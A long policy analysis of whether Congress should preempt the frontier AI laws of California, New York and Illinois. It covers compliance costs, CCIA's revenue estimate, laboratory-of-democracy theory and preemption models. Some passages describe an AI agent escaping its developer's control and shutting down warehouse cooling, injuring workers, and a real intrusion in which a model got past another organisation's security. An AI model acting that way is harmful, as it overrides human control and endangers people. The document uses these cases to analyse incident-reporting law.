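A company that sells one product nationwide may have to satisfy every state that regulates it. Trade groups and several think tanks therefore want Congress to replace the states' AI laws with a single national rule. Their case is strong against laws that dictate how a developer builds a model or what the model may say, but much weaker against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share most of their wording and mainly require developers to produce documents.

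### One model for fifty states

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer, who works at a think tank that favours light regulation, set out the economic argument in an article for the R Street Institute. They write that a pig farmer can keep some pigs in the larger pens that California requires for pork sold there and raise the rest as before. But an AI developer trains a single model and sells it in every state, and they argue that even the richest laboratories cannot afford to train separate models to meet different standards. They add that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in lasting and unexpected ways. A state that demanded such a change could therefore alter the answers that people receive in the other forty-nine.

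Frazier and Thierer overstate the cost of differing state laws. Developers routinely adjust a finished model with extra training, standing instructions and filters, which cost far less than a new training run, so a company could meet many local rules without building a second model. Developers do sometimes find it hard to treat groups of customers differently, however. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign nationals, the company switched them off for everyone.

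Their political objection is that New York and California should not set standards for laboratories outside their borders, whose staff and customers cannot vote there. This worry predates AI. They cite a 1997 article in the Cato Institute's journal, which argued that state regulation of the internet violated the Commerce Clause. Congress has often acted on similar concerns. Thierer told a House committee in September 2025 that Congress had displaced state and local rules in aviation and passed national laws on telecommunications and internet taxes (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

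Those precedents differ in what Congress put in place of the state rules. In aviation, a federal agency certifies the aircraft, so passengers are still protected when states cannot set their own rules. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 only barred certain taxes. It is the closer model for a law that preempts state rules without replacing them, but people did not rely on those taxes to prevent accidents.

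At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that each state might define AI products differently. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers expected the cost to fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might leave the strictest states. Frazier and Thierer share that concern, since a small company may have no compliance lawyers.

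These are real difficulties for companies that run chatbots or social networks or sell hiring software. CCIA has fought such laws state by state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, warning of fragmentation, and that he signed it anyway. None of the examples Schruers gave on the panel came from a frontier law.

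### National security and China

In January 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national framework. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), warned that growing fragmentation threatened national security. Two months earlier, President Trump had written that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", the trade publication CFO Dive reported.

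Some state lawmakers agree that security should be a federal responsibility. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote a frontier bill, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Federal officials also have classified information that states lack. The problem with the coalition's proposal is its timing. If Congress suspended the state frontier laws before writing a replacement, no government in the United States would have a clear right to an incident report in the meantime.

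The argument about China depends on Chinese developers working under simpler rules. Jason Jia-Xi Wu disputes this in *Techno-Federalism*, an article in the Harvard National Security Journal. Wu points out that China's regulations cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and require AI content to reflect "socialist core values". Local governments have also played a large part in testing and carrying out AI policy. Local officials often develop their own policy models, and the central leadership decides whether to extend them nationwide. Wu finds that both China and the United States are moving towards a partly fragmented system, and that technology companies in both countries exploit differences between local governments.

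Wu's account makes it harder to attribute any Chinese lead to a single efficient rulebook. It does not show that fragmentation is harmless, and he accepts that China remains more centralised than the United States. Beijing can end a local experiment that gets in its way, while Washington needs a valid federal law to do so. Whether the frontier laws weaken the United States depends more directly on how much time and money American developers spend complying with them. CCIA is one of the few groups to have estimated the cost of state AI laws.

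### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In November 2025, as members of Congress considered adding preemption to a defence bill, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies that include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The total in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) consists of $39 billion in savings on federal contractors and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

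Wagener bases the smaller sum on the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend over ten years on professional services such as consulting, accounting and law. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and he supposes that a national rule would raise AI use in these firms by 20%. Twenty percent of 15% is 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He gives no evidence for the 20%, and he assumes that competition would make the contractors pass on the savings.

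The larger sum is based on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, generative AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. In an economy of about $44 trillion, that is roughly $660 billion in 2035. Wagener assumes the gain grows from $47 billion in 2026 to that level, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion over the decade. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, and that share of the ten-year gain is $561 billion.

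The estimate depends on Wagener's baseline. His table compares a larger economy, labeled "GDP With Federal Preemption", with the ordinary forecast of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and the difference is all of AI's expected gain. The calculation therefore assumes that AI adds nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress preempts state law. Wagener claims less in his text, where he writes that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035. If "most" meant 60%, the extra revenue would fall to about $337 billion. With the 20% from his calculation about contractors, it would be about $112 billion.

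Wagener calls his figure conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four he considered. That forecast is a cautious estimate of how much AI will add to the economy, but he also credits preemption with the entire gain, the largest share possible.

An earlier version of the estimate suggests that the total is only loosely tied to evidence about state laws. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published in May, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. In that version, Wagener counted the same extra $120 billion of output each year, while in November he let the gain build up over time. The estimate more than doubled in six months because he changed his forecast of AI's growth, and both versions credit preemption with all of it.

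Independent forecasts show smaller effects, though none isolates the cost of state laws. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from a centre-left think tank, puts AI's entire budget effect at about $435 billion by 2035, less than CCIA attributes to preemption alone. It also notes that CBO, in its February 2026 outlook, expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in productive efficiency. That is about 1% over a decade, or two-thirds of Penn Wharton's gain. CBO generally assumes that current law continues, and in February 2026 SB 53 was in force and Congress had preempted nothing, so its forecast is hard to reconcile with an AI gain of zero under those conditions.

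Tax revenue may not rise in step with GDP either. A Yale team cited in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) found that federal revenue in 2030 would change little if AI raises growth only slowly. Even with rapid growth and a smaller share of income going to workers, the team expected $216 billion more revenue that year, against a deficit of $2.2 trillion. CCIA calculates that a gain of less than 1% of GDP would bring in $47 billion of extra revenue in 2030. One reason for the difference is that the federal government taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital, so growth that goes mainly to owners brings in less.

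### What the estimate leaves out about frontier laws

Wagener studies all state laws that single out AI. He counts 131 enacted in 2025, but his data end on July 10, before Newsom signed SB 53, and include none of the three frontier laws. In his table, Texas, Utah and North Dakota enacted 32 of the 131 laws, while California, New York and Illinois enacted nine. CFO Dive reported that deepfakes and chatbot safety were the most pressing subjects for state lawmakers that year.

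His numbers give a rough idea of how disruptive the frontier laws would have to be to matter on this scale. If they delayed all of AI's economic gains by one month, the Treasury would lose about a twelfth of the final year's $114 billion, or $9.5 billion over the decade. But the laws don't require a delay, because a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. They could do more damage if fear of penalties kept a company from releasing a model at all, though a fine of $1 million is small next to the revenue from a leading model.

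Consumer privacy is the closest precedent for a patchwork of state laws, since nineteen states had passed their own by 2024 while Congress had failed to agree on a national one. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually sides with the industry, estimated that if all fifty states had different privacy laws, complying with those of other states could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses bearing at least a fifth. An assessment prepared for California's attorney general in 2019 put the initial cost of that state's privacy act at up to $55 billion, assuming about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. Both studies are forecasts and do not measure what companies spent.

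Even if these totals are accurate, they do not apply to frontier AI. Privacy laws are expensive because they cover so many businesses, while the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its computing threshold. If all 15 paid California's large-company figure of $2 million for each of the three frontier laws, the initial cost would be $90 million.

### One accident, three states

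Suppose an AI agent that a large developer uses internally escapes the developer's control and shuts down the cooling at a chemical warehouse in Ohio, injuring two workers. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, May 4, 2027, the developer's engineers know that their model caused the shutdown, but they have not yet cut off its access to other sites. All three laws treat a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so the company has little room to dispute that it must report.

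| Deadline | What the company owes | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, May 5, 9 a.m. | Warning of imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Friday, May 7, 9 a.m. | Incident report | Not yet due | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Wednesday, May 19 | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Due earlier | Due earlier |
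| Next quarterly filing | Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| 30 days after a material change | New safety framework, with reasons | Company website | Company website | Company website; framework duty starts in 2028 |
| Release of a substantially modified model | Transparency report | Company website | Company website | Company website, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |

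A single warning could probably satisfy all three states on Wednesday. Each law requires the warning to go to an authority suited to the incident, but none requires that authority to be in its own state, so calling the police and fire service in Ohio should be enough.

A company can also write a one-page incident report and send it to four offices. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain account and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53* (2025). New York's form has the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and so does the form in the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. All three states let developers amend a report later, so a company can file before its engineers fully understand the incident. All three also exempt the reports from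 public records requests, so filing in one state does not expose what the company told another.

The later duties overlap in the same way. One quarterly summary, one revised framework and one system card could serve all three states, if the company puts the risk summaries in the machine-readable form that only Illinois requires. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spent 20 hours on each of the three extra filings of the incident report, the company would pay $60,000. Its yearly revenue would be more than $500 million.

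The less obvious cost is that three sets of officials will interpret the same words. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold for a report. An attorney general in Illinois could read the same definition the other way and seek up to $1 million from a company that had relied on California's view. Illinois also accepts only a federal standard as a substitute for its own rules, so a developer cannot rely on a report it filed in New York. A careful company will therefore report to all three states whenever any one of them might expect it to. Companies may end up filing more reports than the laws require, which would be a burden for them but probably welcome to officials who received no report about the year's most important incident.

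If the agent had also copied customer records, the company would have had to notify people under the data breach law of every state where those customers lived. All fifty states have one, with different definitions and deadlines, and many of the deadlines are between 30 and 60 days. Companies have complained for years about these laws, which are a far larger burden than the three frontier laws combined.

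### How alike the frontier laws are

Much of the similarity between the state laws comes from bargaining. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless its whole text was replaced with California's law. The sponsor accepted much of the Californian wording to save the rest of the bill. Illinois then followed the same model.

Some differences remain. Illinois and New York both make large developers register and share the cost of administration, but Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two. Only Illinois requires an audit. Illinois and California also define a frontier developer slightly differently, which could matter to start-ups. California's definition covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The Illinois wording is looser, and a lawyer could argue that it also covers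 a start-up that downloads and retrains someone else's large model, because the count includes the original training run. A court would probably reject that reading, but the Illinois legislature could remove the doubt in one sentence.

Apart from that uncertainty, these laws require little of small companies. They don't apply to a business that builds a product on another company's model and doesn't train a frontier model itself. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents and provide a short notice with each model. Nobody outside the industry has an exact count of the companies covered, but starting in 2027, Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that register.

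More states could pass frontier AI laws. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill in 2026 and told the December panel that he would bring it back. Like the existing laws, it would require safety protocols and incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems. If twenty states enacted copies, each with its own office, a developer would send the same incident report to more than twenty places and answer to twenty attorneys general. That would strengthen the patchwork argument even if the texts were identical. A shared filing system, or an agreement among states to accept one another's reports, would remove most of the paperwork but not the risk of conflicting interpretations.

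Audits are the most likely source of real differences between state laws. Schruers told the panel that lawmakers first have to decide what an AI audit measures and against which standard, and states could easily decide differently. A bill in the New York State Senate would introduce a third-party verifier to check whether a developer complied with its own framework. The bill excludes only the developer's affiliates from that role, while Illinois bars any financial interest between the auditor and the developer. An auditor that met the Illinois test could probably work for both states. If New York later asked auditors to judge whether a framework was good enough, which Illinois does not do, one audit would no longer cover both.

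### Whether the strictest state sets national practice

Companies often adopt the rules of a large, strict market everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies worldwide. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accept that the effect exists but deny that it shows approval of European rules. They argue that Meta rebuilt its data systems to comply with European privacy law because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and had already paid heavily for violations.

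State frontier laws should have a similar effect wherever a single document serves every state. In the Ohio example, the company must finish its incident report by Friday for New York and Illinois and has no reason to hold back California's copy until May 19, so the 72-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one in practice. Published documents reach other states even more easily, since people in Texas can read a safety framework on a website as easily as people in California. From 2028, they will also be able to read the published version of each Illinois audit, so Illinois will in effect have required outside audits for the whole country.

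Other duties apply only in the state that imposes them. A developer can pay registration fees to New York without paying any other state. It may offer its anonymous reporting channel to staff in every state, but an employee in Texas would not gain California's legal protection against dismissal. If one state required a model to refuse certain requests, the developer could follow that rule nationwide only if no other state required the model to answer them.

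To the extent that the strictest state law becomes the national practice, developers follow one set of rules and differences between state laws cost them little. This weakens the industry's complaint about the frontier laws in particular. The remaining objection is that the wrong people chose the rules. Frazier and Thierer mostly dispute which government should write these laws. They call the final California and New York laws more moderate than the earlier drafts, and they suggest that Congress could adopt similar standards through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

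That objection has some weight, because a national practice set by one state would spread that state's mistakes too. If every developer adopted a poor safety standard written by New York, no companies would be left under different rules for comparison. The risk is small while the laws only require companies to describe and follow their own plans, but it would grow if a state began to dictate what those plans contain.

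## The case for state experiments and what they have taught

The usual defence of letting one state go first is that its mistakes affect only that state. Justice Louis Brandeis (1932) made the best-known version of this argument in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, where he wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of state AI laws still rely on this argument. The frontier laws have taught lawmakers a lot about what a legislature will pass, and one useful thing about how to write a reporting duty. It is still unknown whether the laws make models any safer, and most ways of finding out are poor.

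### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared that making ice for sale was a public business, much like running a utility. Anyone entering the business needed a licence, and the state could refuse one if existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. Ernest Liebmann bought land there and began building a rival plant without a licence, so the company sued to stop him. The Supreme Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing the law.

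Brandeis argued that scientists and inventors had succeeded through trial and error, and that governments needed the same freedom to experiment. He did not claim that the law was wise. He was writing during the Depression, when many people blamed unbridled competition for the collapse of business, and he admitted that nobody knew whether they were right or whether the remedy would be worse than the problem. He wanted the nation as well as the states to be free to experiment, which people who quote him in favour of state power tend to leave out.

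The economist Michael Giberson (2012) objected that Oklahoma's experiment stopped private businesses from running their own, since Liebmann wanted to find out whether the city could support another ice plant. The objection has little force against California's SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own precautions. It would have more force against the minimum standards proposed in New York, because a developer with a better but unusual method might have to give it up.

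### The modern case for AI

Rubenstein makes the fullest argument for state experiments with AI. A single national policy has to cover everyone, so Congress risks regulating too early or too late. If states act separately, some can move first while others wait, and officials can compare several policies in the time it would take Congress to try one. He also sees value in bills that never become law. Because SB 1047 had a real chance of passing, companies had to reveal what they would accept. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed it, although they had expressed support for government oversight at congressional hearings.

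Rubenstein also argues that states protect dissent, because they can keep a policy that a new President abandons. In a small example, California adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden set in 2023, writing it into law eight months after President Trump revoked Biden's order. AI policy that reverses with every change of President is hard for companies as well as for safety advocates. An opponent would still call California's decision obstruction, and Rubenstein accepts that such friction has drawbacks.

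Some Republicans also like the idea. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the Washington panel in December 2026 that states "are laboratories of democracy" whose tests give federal lawmakers examples to build on. According to Keith, he criticised a bill in Congress that would block state laws for three years, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Fiefia's remark also creates a problem for his own side, because if three years is a lifetime, the findings from a state experiment may be out of date by the time anyone has collected them. He would leave catastrophic risks to Washington and keep subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online for the states. The laboratory argument is strongest for those subjects, because the harms happen often enough to be counted.

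### Why a state might wait for others

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), Susan Rose-Ackerman raised the classic economic doubt about Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. A state that tests a policy bears the whole burden, while other states can copy the result for free. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to let other states go first.

Suppose that developing and testing an AI rule costs 10, and that five states would each gain 4 from the tested rule. Together they would gain 20, but a state that paid for the work alone would lose 6. If the five split the cost evenly, each would come out 2 ahead. If one refused to pay and the other four covered the cost, it would gain the full 4 and they would each still gain 1.5. Because every state knows it could do better by leaving the cost to the others, the rule may never be tested.

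The problem gets worse once one state has started. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two states that can each test a policy and then copy whichever one works. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of working, is worth 1 to each state that adopts it, and costs 0.4 to test. A state on its own would run the test, since its expected benefit is 0.5. If its neighbour is already testing a different policy, however, a second test helps only if the neighbour's policy fails and its own succeeds. The chance of that is 25%, so the state's expected benefit is 0.25, which is less than the cost, and it doesn't run the test. But a success would help both states, so the second test is worth 0.5 to the two together, and the country runs one experiment when it should run two.

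California went first anyway. In the five-state example, it would need to gain at least 6 more from going first than the other states would, and that extra gain might come from several sources.

One reason is California's size. If the rule were worth 12 to California because so many of the companies and their customers are there, the state would come out ahead even if everyone else copied it for free. Another is influence over national policy. Callander and Harstad find that states experiment more when they expect a central government to impose one policy on everyone later, because each wants its own policy to be chosen. They call this a "policy tournament". California has a strong reason to compete, since a national rule written for its largest companies by people who dislike them could greatly reduce its tax revenue. The governor and the bill's author also get credit for going first, which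 they don't have to share with politicians elsewhere.

The simplest reason may be that the law cost the state little. Developers pay most of the cost of a disclosure duty, and the California Department of Justice asked for only $4.3 million to carry out its part. Drafting such a rule costs a state very little, but checking whether it works costs much more, because the state would need people who can examine models and time to follow what happens. Every other state could use the findings too, so Rose-Ackerman's argument implies that states will pass laws readily and spend too little on evaluating them. The frontier laws fit that pattern fairly well so far.

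### The groups behind the bills

*The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) argues that state governments have too little money and too few incentives to invent much, and that most policy innovation comes from national networks of interest groups, activists and funders. One of its examples is an Iowa law that weakened public-sector unions after Republicans won full control of the state government in 2016. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from a national conservative group, a second network supplied policy briefs, and Americans for Prosperity campaigned for it and pressed lawmakers to pledge their support.

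Groups like Americans for Prosperity care more about the policy than about which government adopts it. The group worked through a state in the Iowa case, but it led the coalition that asked Congress in January 2026 to preempt state AI laws.

The origins of SB 53 partly fit this account. A floor analysis for the California Legislature names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Lawmakers who wrote AI safety bills in California, New York and Illinois also work together, as their joint call for a safety pact showed. Rubenstein mentions a working group on AI with more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. He sees states more as staging grounds where the same coalitions try to pass their policies than as fifty independent laboratories.

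The experts also move between roles. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report that Governor Newsom commissioned and of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which covers how to carry out the resulting law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, helped lead the first report and contributed to the second. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. His move is probably good for the office, which needs people who understand the subject, but it also means that a fairly small circle has designed and studied the policy and now helps administer it.

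State officials still did more than Tyler and Gerken's account might suggest. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill that the network wanted and set up the expert group himself, and Governor Hochul insisted on rewriting New York's act. The governors decided which of the advocates' ideas became law. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had also weakened SB 53, so the companies helped write it too.

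This history helps explain how the frontier laws avoided the free-rider problem, since outside groups paid for much of the drafting and persuasion. It offers less hope of learning from the results, because a group that already wants a policy will push it wherever it has allies in office and has little reason to wait for evidence.

### What a real experiment would need

Other governments can learn about safety from a state law if it differs from laws elsewhere, someone measures its effects, enough time passes for those effects to appear, and other lawmakers use what they learn. The frontier AI laws do poorly on all four conditions.

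The forty-seven states without a frontier law make a poor control group because a developer trains one model and publishes one framework, so people in Texas use the same product as people in California. Comparing the two states would show no effect even if SB 53 worked perfectly. Comparing 2025 with 2026 would not isolate the law's effect either, because the models changed so much between those years. Companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold could be compared with those just below it, but too few companies exceed the computing threshold to study.

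The more useful differences may be between companies, because each one writes its own framework. Researchers could ask which promises were specific enough to check and which companies kept them. They would still have trouble comparing documents that use different terms and tests. A company with a strict framework may also be more careful in other ways.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether a law works. If the chance of one is 1% a year without a law and 0.5% with a good one, the chance of ten years with no catastrophe is about 90% without the law and 95% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the law had halved the risk.

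Researchers would have to measure smaller events, such as near misses, thefts of model weights, or how often a developer released a model without the tests it had promised. California collects some of this information, but officials in other states will see only the anonymised yearly summary that the public gets.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the frontier laws affect safety. The closest work assesses the text of laws and bills. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment, because the act calls for companies to disclose their intentions but not for verified compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with the European Union's AI Act and companies' voluntary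 commitments. These comparisons can help someone draft a law, but they cannot show whether a law made a model safer.

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. Singer and colleagues treat California's experiment as still in basic design, with open questions about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. The answers could change what the law does, and a study of its first year would mostly show how a state agency learned its job.

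**Learning.** Other states have certainly followed California, but mostly before there was anything to learn from it.

### How the duties spread

Lawmakers can copy a bill's text before anyone knows whether the policy works. *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine?* lists observation, imitation and economic pressure as ways policies spread between states despite free-riding. Frontier AI laws have spread by imitation. The main duties appeared in one bill after another, and each time legislators had almost no results to go on.

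| Duty | How it moved | Results available when the latest state adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage above 10^26 training operations | Biden's order (2023), SB 1047, SB 53, New York, Illinois | Companies could apply the number; no evidence that it picked out the dangerous models |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | SB 1047, SB 53, New York, Illinois | Six months of published frameworks; one disputed claim of a violation |
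| Report serious incidents | SB 1047 (72 hours), SB 53 (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) | No public reports |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047, early New York and Illinois bills, a draft of SB 53, the Illinois act | No audit under any state law |

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California learned mainly about politics. Eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened against SB 1047, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom's veto then showed that a ban on unreasonable risk could not get past the governor, and Senator Wiener returned with a bill that could. His office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. That was a sensible response, but because SB 1047 never took effect, its veto is no evidence that it would have failed to make models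 safer.

The expert group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information needed for better rules later. It also warned that early choices are hard to undo, and advised officials to find ways to adjust thresholds as the technology changes. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer from 2027, according to MultiState. The final act gives that decision to the legislature, so California will find it harder to act on what it learns.

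New York accepted California's wording in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect. Hochul was copying a compromise that a large state's industry had shown it would accept. MultiState had suggested another reason two months earlier, that aligned laws might better withstand a federal attempt to override them. Both reasons are unrelated to how well the law worked, and they fit the policy tournament, in which states that expect a national rule settle on similar policies, hoping Congress will pick theirs.

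Illinois's audit requirement is new, although the 2025 California report mentions earlier bills in Illinois and New York that would have required yearly third-party audits. The requirement creates the first real difference between state laws that other states can study, but it covers every large developer, so there will be no unaudited large companies for comparison. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to handle the conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its auditor. A few years of Illinois reports could show them how to handle that conflict, but if they act next year, they will have to decide without that evidence, as Illinois did.

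A state that copies another's rules early risks copying their flaws. Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, which California officials later judged to fall outside that definition. New York had also copied the definition, so both states had the same gap. Had they waited a few months, they could have fixed it before legislating.

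This is the one clear lesson that the state laws have produced. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a fix that OpenAI proposed for SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an intrusion like July's without anyone having to prove that it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

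New York may be able to apply the lesson sooner than California because its new office can consider further reporting duties without a new statute. If New York adopted a broader duty and California did not, officials could compare how many reports each state received, how early they arrived and how many concerned trivial faults. This would be a real experiment on a small question, but it would require the two states to have different rules. Companies want identical rules because they are cheaper to follow, though officials would learn less from them, and the California report itself advised states to pioneer new policies "while working toward harmonization".

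Members of Congress have proposed frontier AI bills with many of the same duties as the state laws, which OpenAI called a foundation for what could become a national standard. At the December panel, Alan Butler of EPIC urged Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them. To do that well, Congress would need to know which protections work, but for now it can only compare how strict they look on paper.

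### When a failure crosses state lines

Brandeis could reasonably expect the effects of a bad ice law to stay in Oklahoma. Residents might pay too much for ice, and people in Kansas would notice and keep their own market open. But a frontier model that helps someone release a pathogen in California endangers people in Kansas too, whatever their legislature has decided.

The same fact makes Rose-Ackerman's problem worse. In the ice example, other states could copy Oklahoma's knowledge, but they would still have to pass a law to benefit from it. A precaution built into a frontier model protects everyone immediately. Suppose a precaution costs California 10 and prevents harm worth 50, spread evenly over the country's population. About one American in nine lives in California, so Californians would avoid less than 6 of that harm, and the state would lose by paying for it. Developers bear most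 of the direct cost of the current laws, so this is less of an obstacle today. It would become serious if a state had to hire model testers, or if a strict rule drove a company and its tax payments elsewhere.

A state law endangers the rest of the country only if it leaves people less protected than they would be without it. Critics can argue that a state has no business experimenting with a danger it cannot contain, but this confuses the risk from the technology with the risk from the law. The models would exist without SB 53, and people in Kansas are no worse off because a company has to publish its safety plan in California. They could be worse off if a weak law persuaded Congress that the problem was under control, or if companies made vaguer promises once a court could enforce them.

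A strict state law that turns out badly would also do harm across the country, so states have good reason to begin with rules that are easy to reverse. A disclosure duty is easier to reverse than a ban or a mandatory change in training.

A state cannot safely wait for a major failure to show whether its law was strong enough. Any useful experiment has to rely on smaller failures, in which a model gets out of control and someone stops it in time. The July intrusion was one of these, and it exposed a gap in three state laws while doing only as much harm as the country could bear. Under the definition all three states now share, the next developer to have such an accident may not have to report it to officials.

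## How Congress could divide the work between Washington and the states

Congress could close the gap that the July intrusion exposed by creating a single national incident-reporting requirement. It would then have to decide what happens to state laws on the same subject. Members' proposals since 2025 range from suspending nearly all state AI law to keeping every state rule that is stricter than the federal one.

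### Four kinds of federal law

Congress can set federal duties as a ceiling, which bars states from adding to them, or as a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws. It can also bar state laws for only a few years, after which states may act again unless Congress renews the bar. Under any of these approaches, Congress can write the rules itself and let state attorneys general enforce them in court.

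Congress could require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 also requires a framework, but it gives developers 15 days to report incidents and protects whistleblowers.

| Kind of federal law | What happens to SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | California can no longer enforce its framework and incident duties. Its whistleblower protection survives only if the federal bar leaves that subject alone. |
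| Floor | The 72-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one. Any part of SB 53 that is stricter than the federal law stays in force. |
| Three-year bar | California's duties stop for three years and then resume, unless Congress extends the bar. |
| Federal rules with state enforcement | California's attorney general can sue under the federal law for federal penalties, whether or not SB 53 survives. |

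### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious proposal would have restricted the states without creating any federal duties. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium that, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. The moratorium's supporters later renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that apply to everyone and made it a condition of new broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The House version would have made SB 53 unenforceable from the day Governor Newsom signed it.

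Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes want neither the federal government nor the states to regulate. In 1978 it cut back federal control of airlines and barred state laws on their "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their laws on airport zoning, damaged luggage and much else. He objects to the moratorium because it covered a whole technology at a stage when nobody could know which problems would turn out to be local. If Congress had done the same in the early days of electricity, he writes, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

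A bare ban on state laws also raises a constitutional problem under *Murphy*, because it would not regulate private conduct. The problem may be mostly one of wording. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court read the airline law as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares, and a future moratorium could similarly give AI developers a right.

### Congress's record with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress has usually overridden state technology laws to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state whose rule was about to spread, or to draw on federal expertise. Their paper, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, was published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and covers the history of preemption in other industries. Congress has rarely preempted a whole policy area, and it has typically replaced the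 state laws it overrode with a federal rule.

Food labels are one example. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. State leaders feared it would be weak. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change, which made the rules a ceiling with state enforcement.

Congress divided the work differently for cars. California set the country's first vehicle emission limits in the early 1960s. The auto industry argued at first that California was a special case, and wanted national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California to seek a waiver. The industry had learned that it could accept two standards but not more.

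Congress can act quickly against a single state, as it did after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed an act that barred states from requiring such labels and set a far weaker federal standard. Vermont was alone, but about half the states had similar proposals pending, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk.

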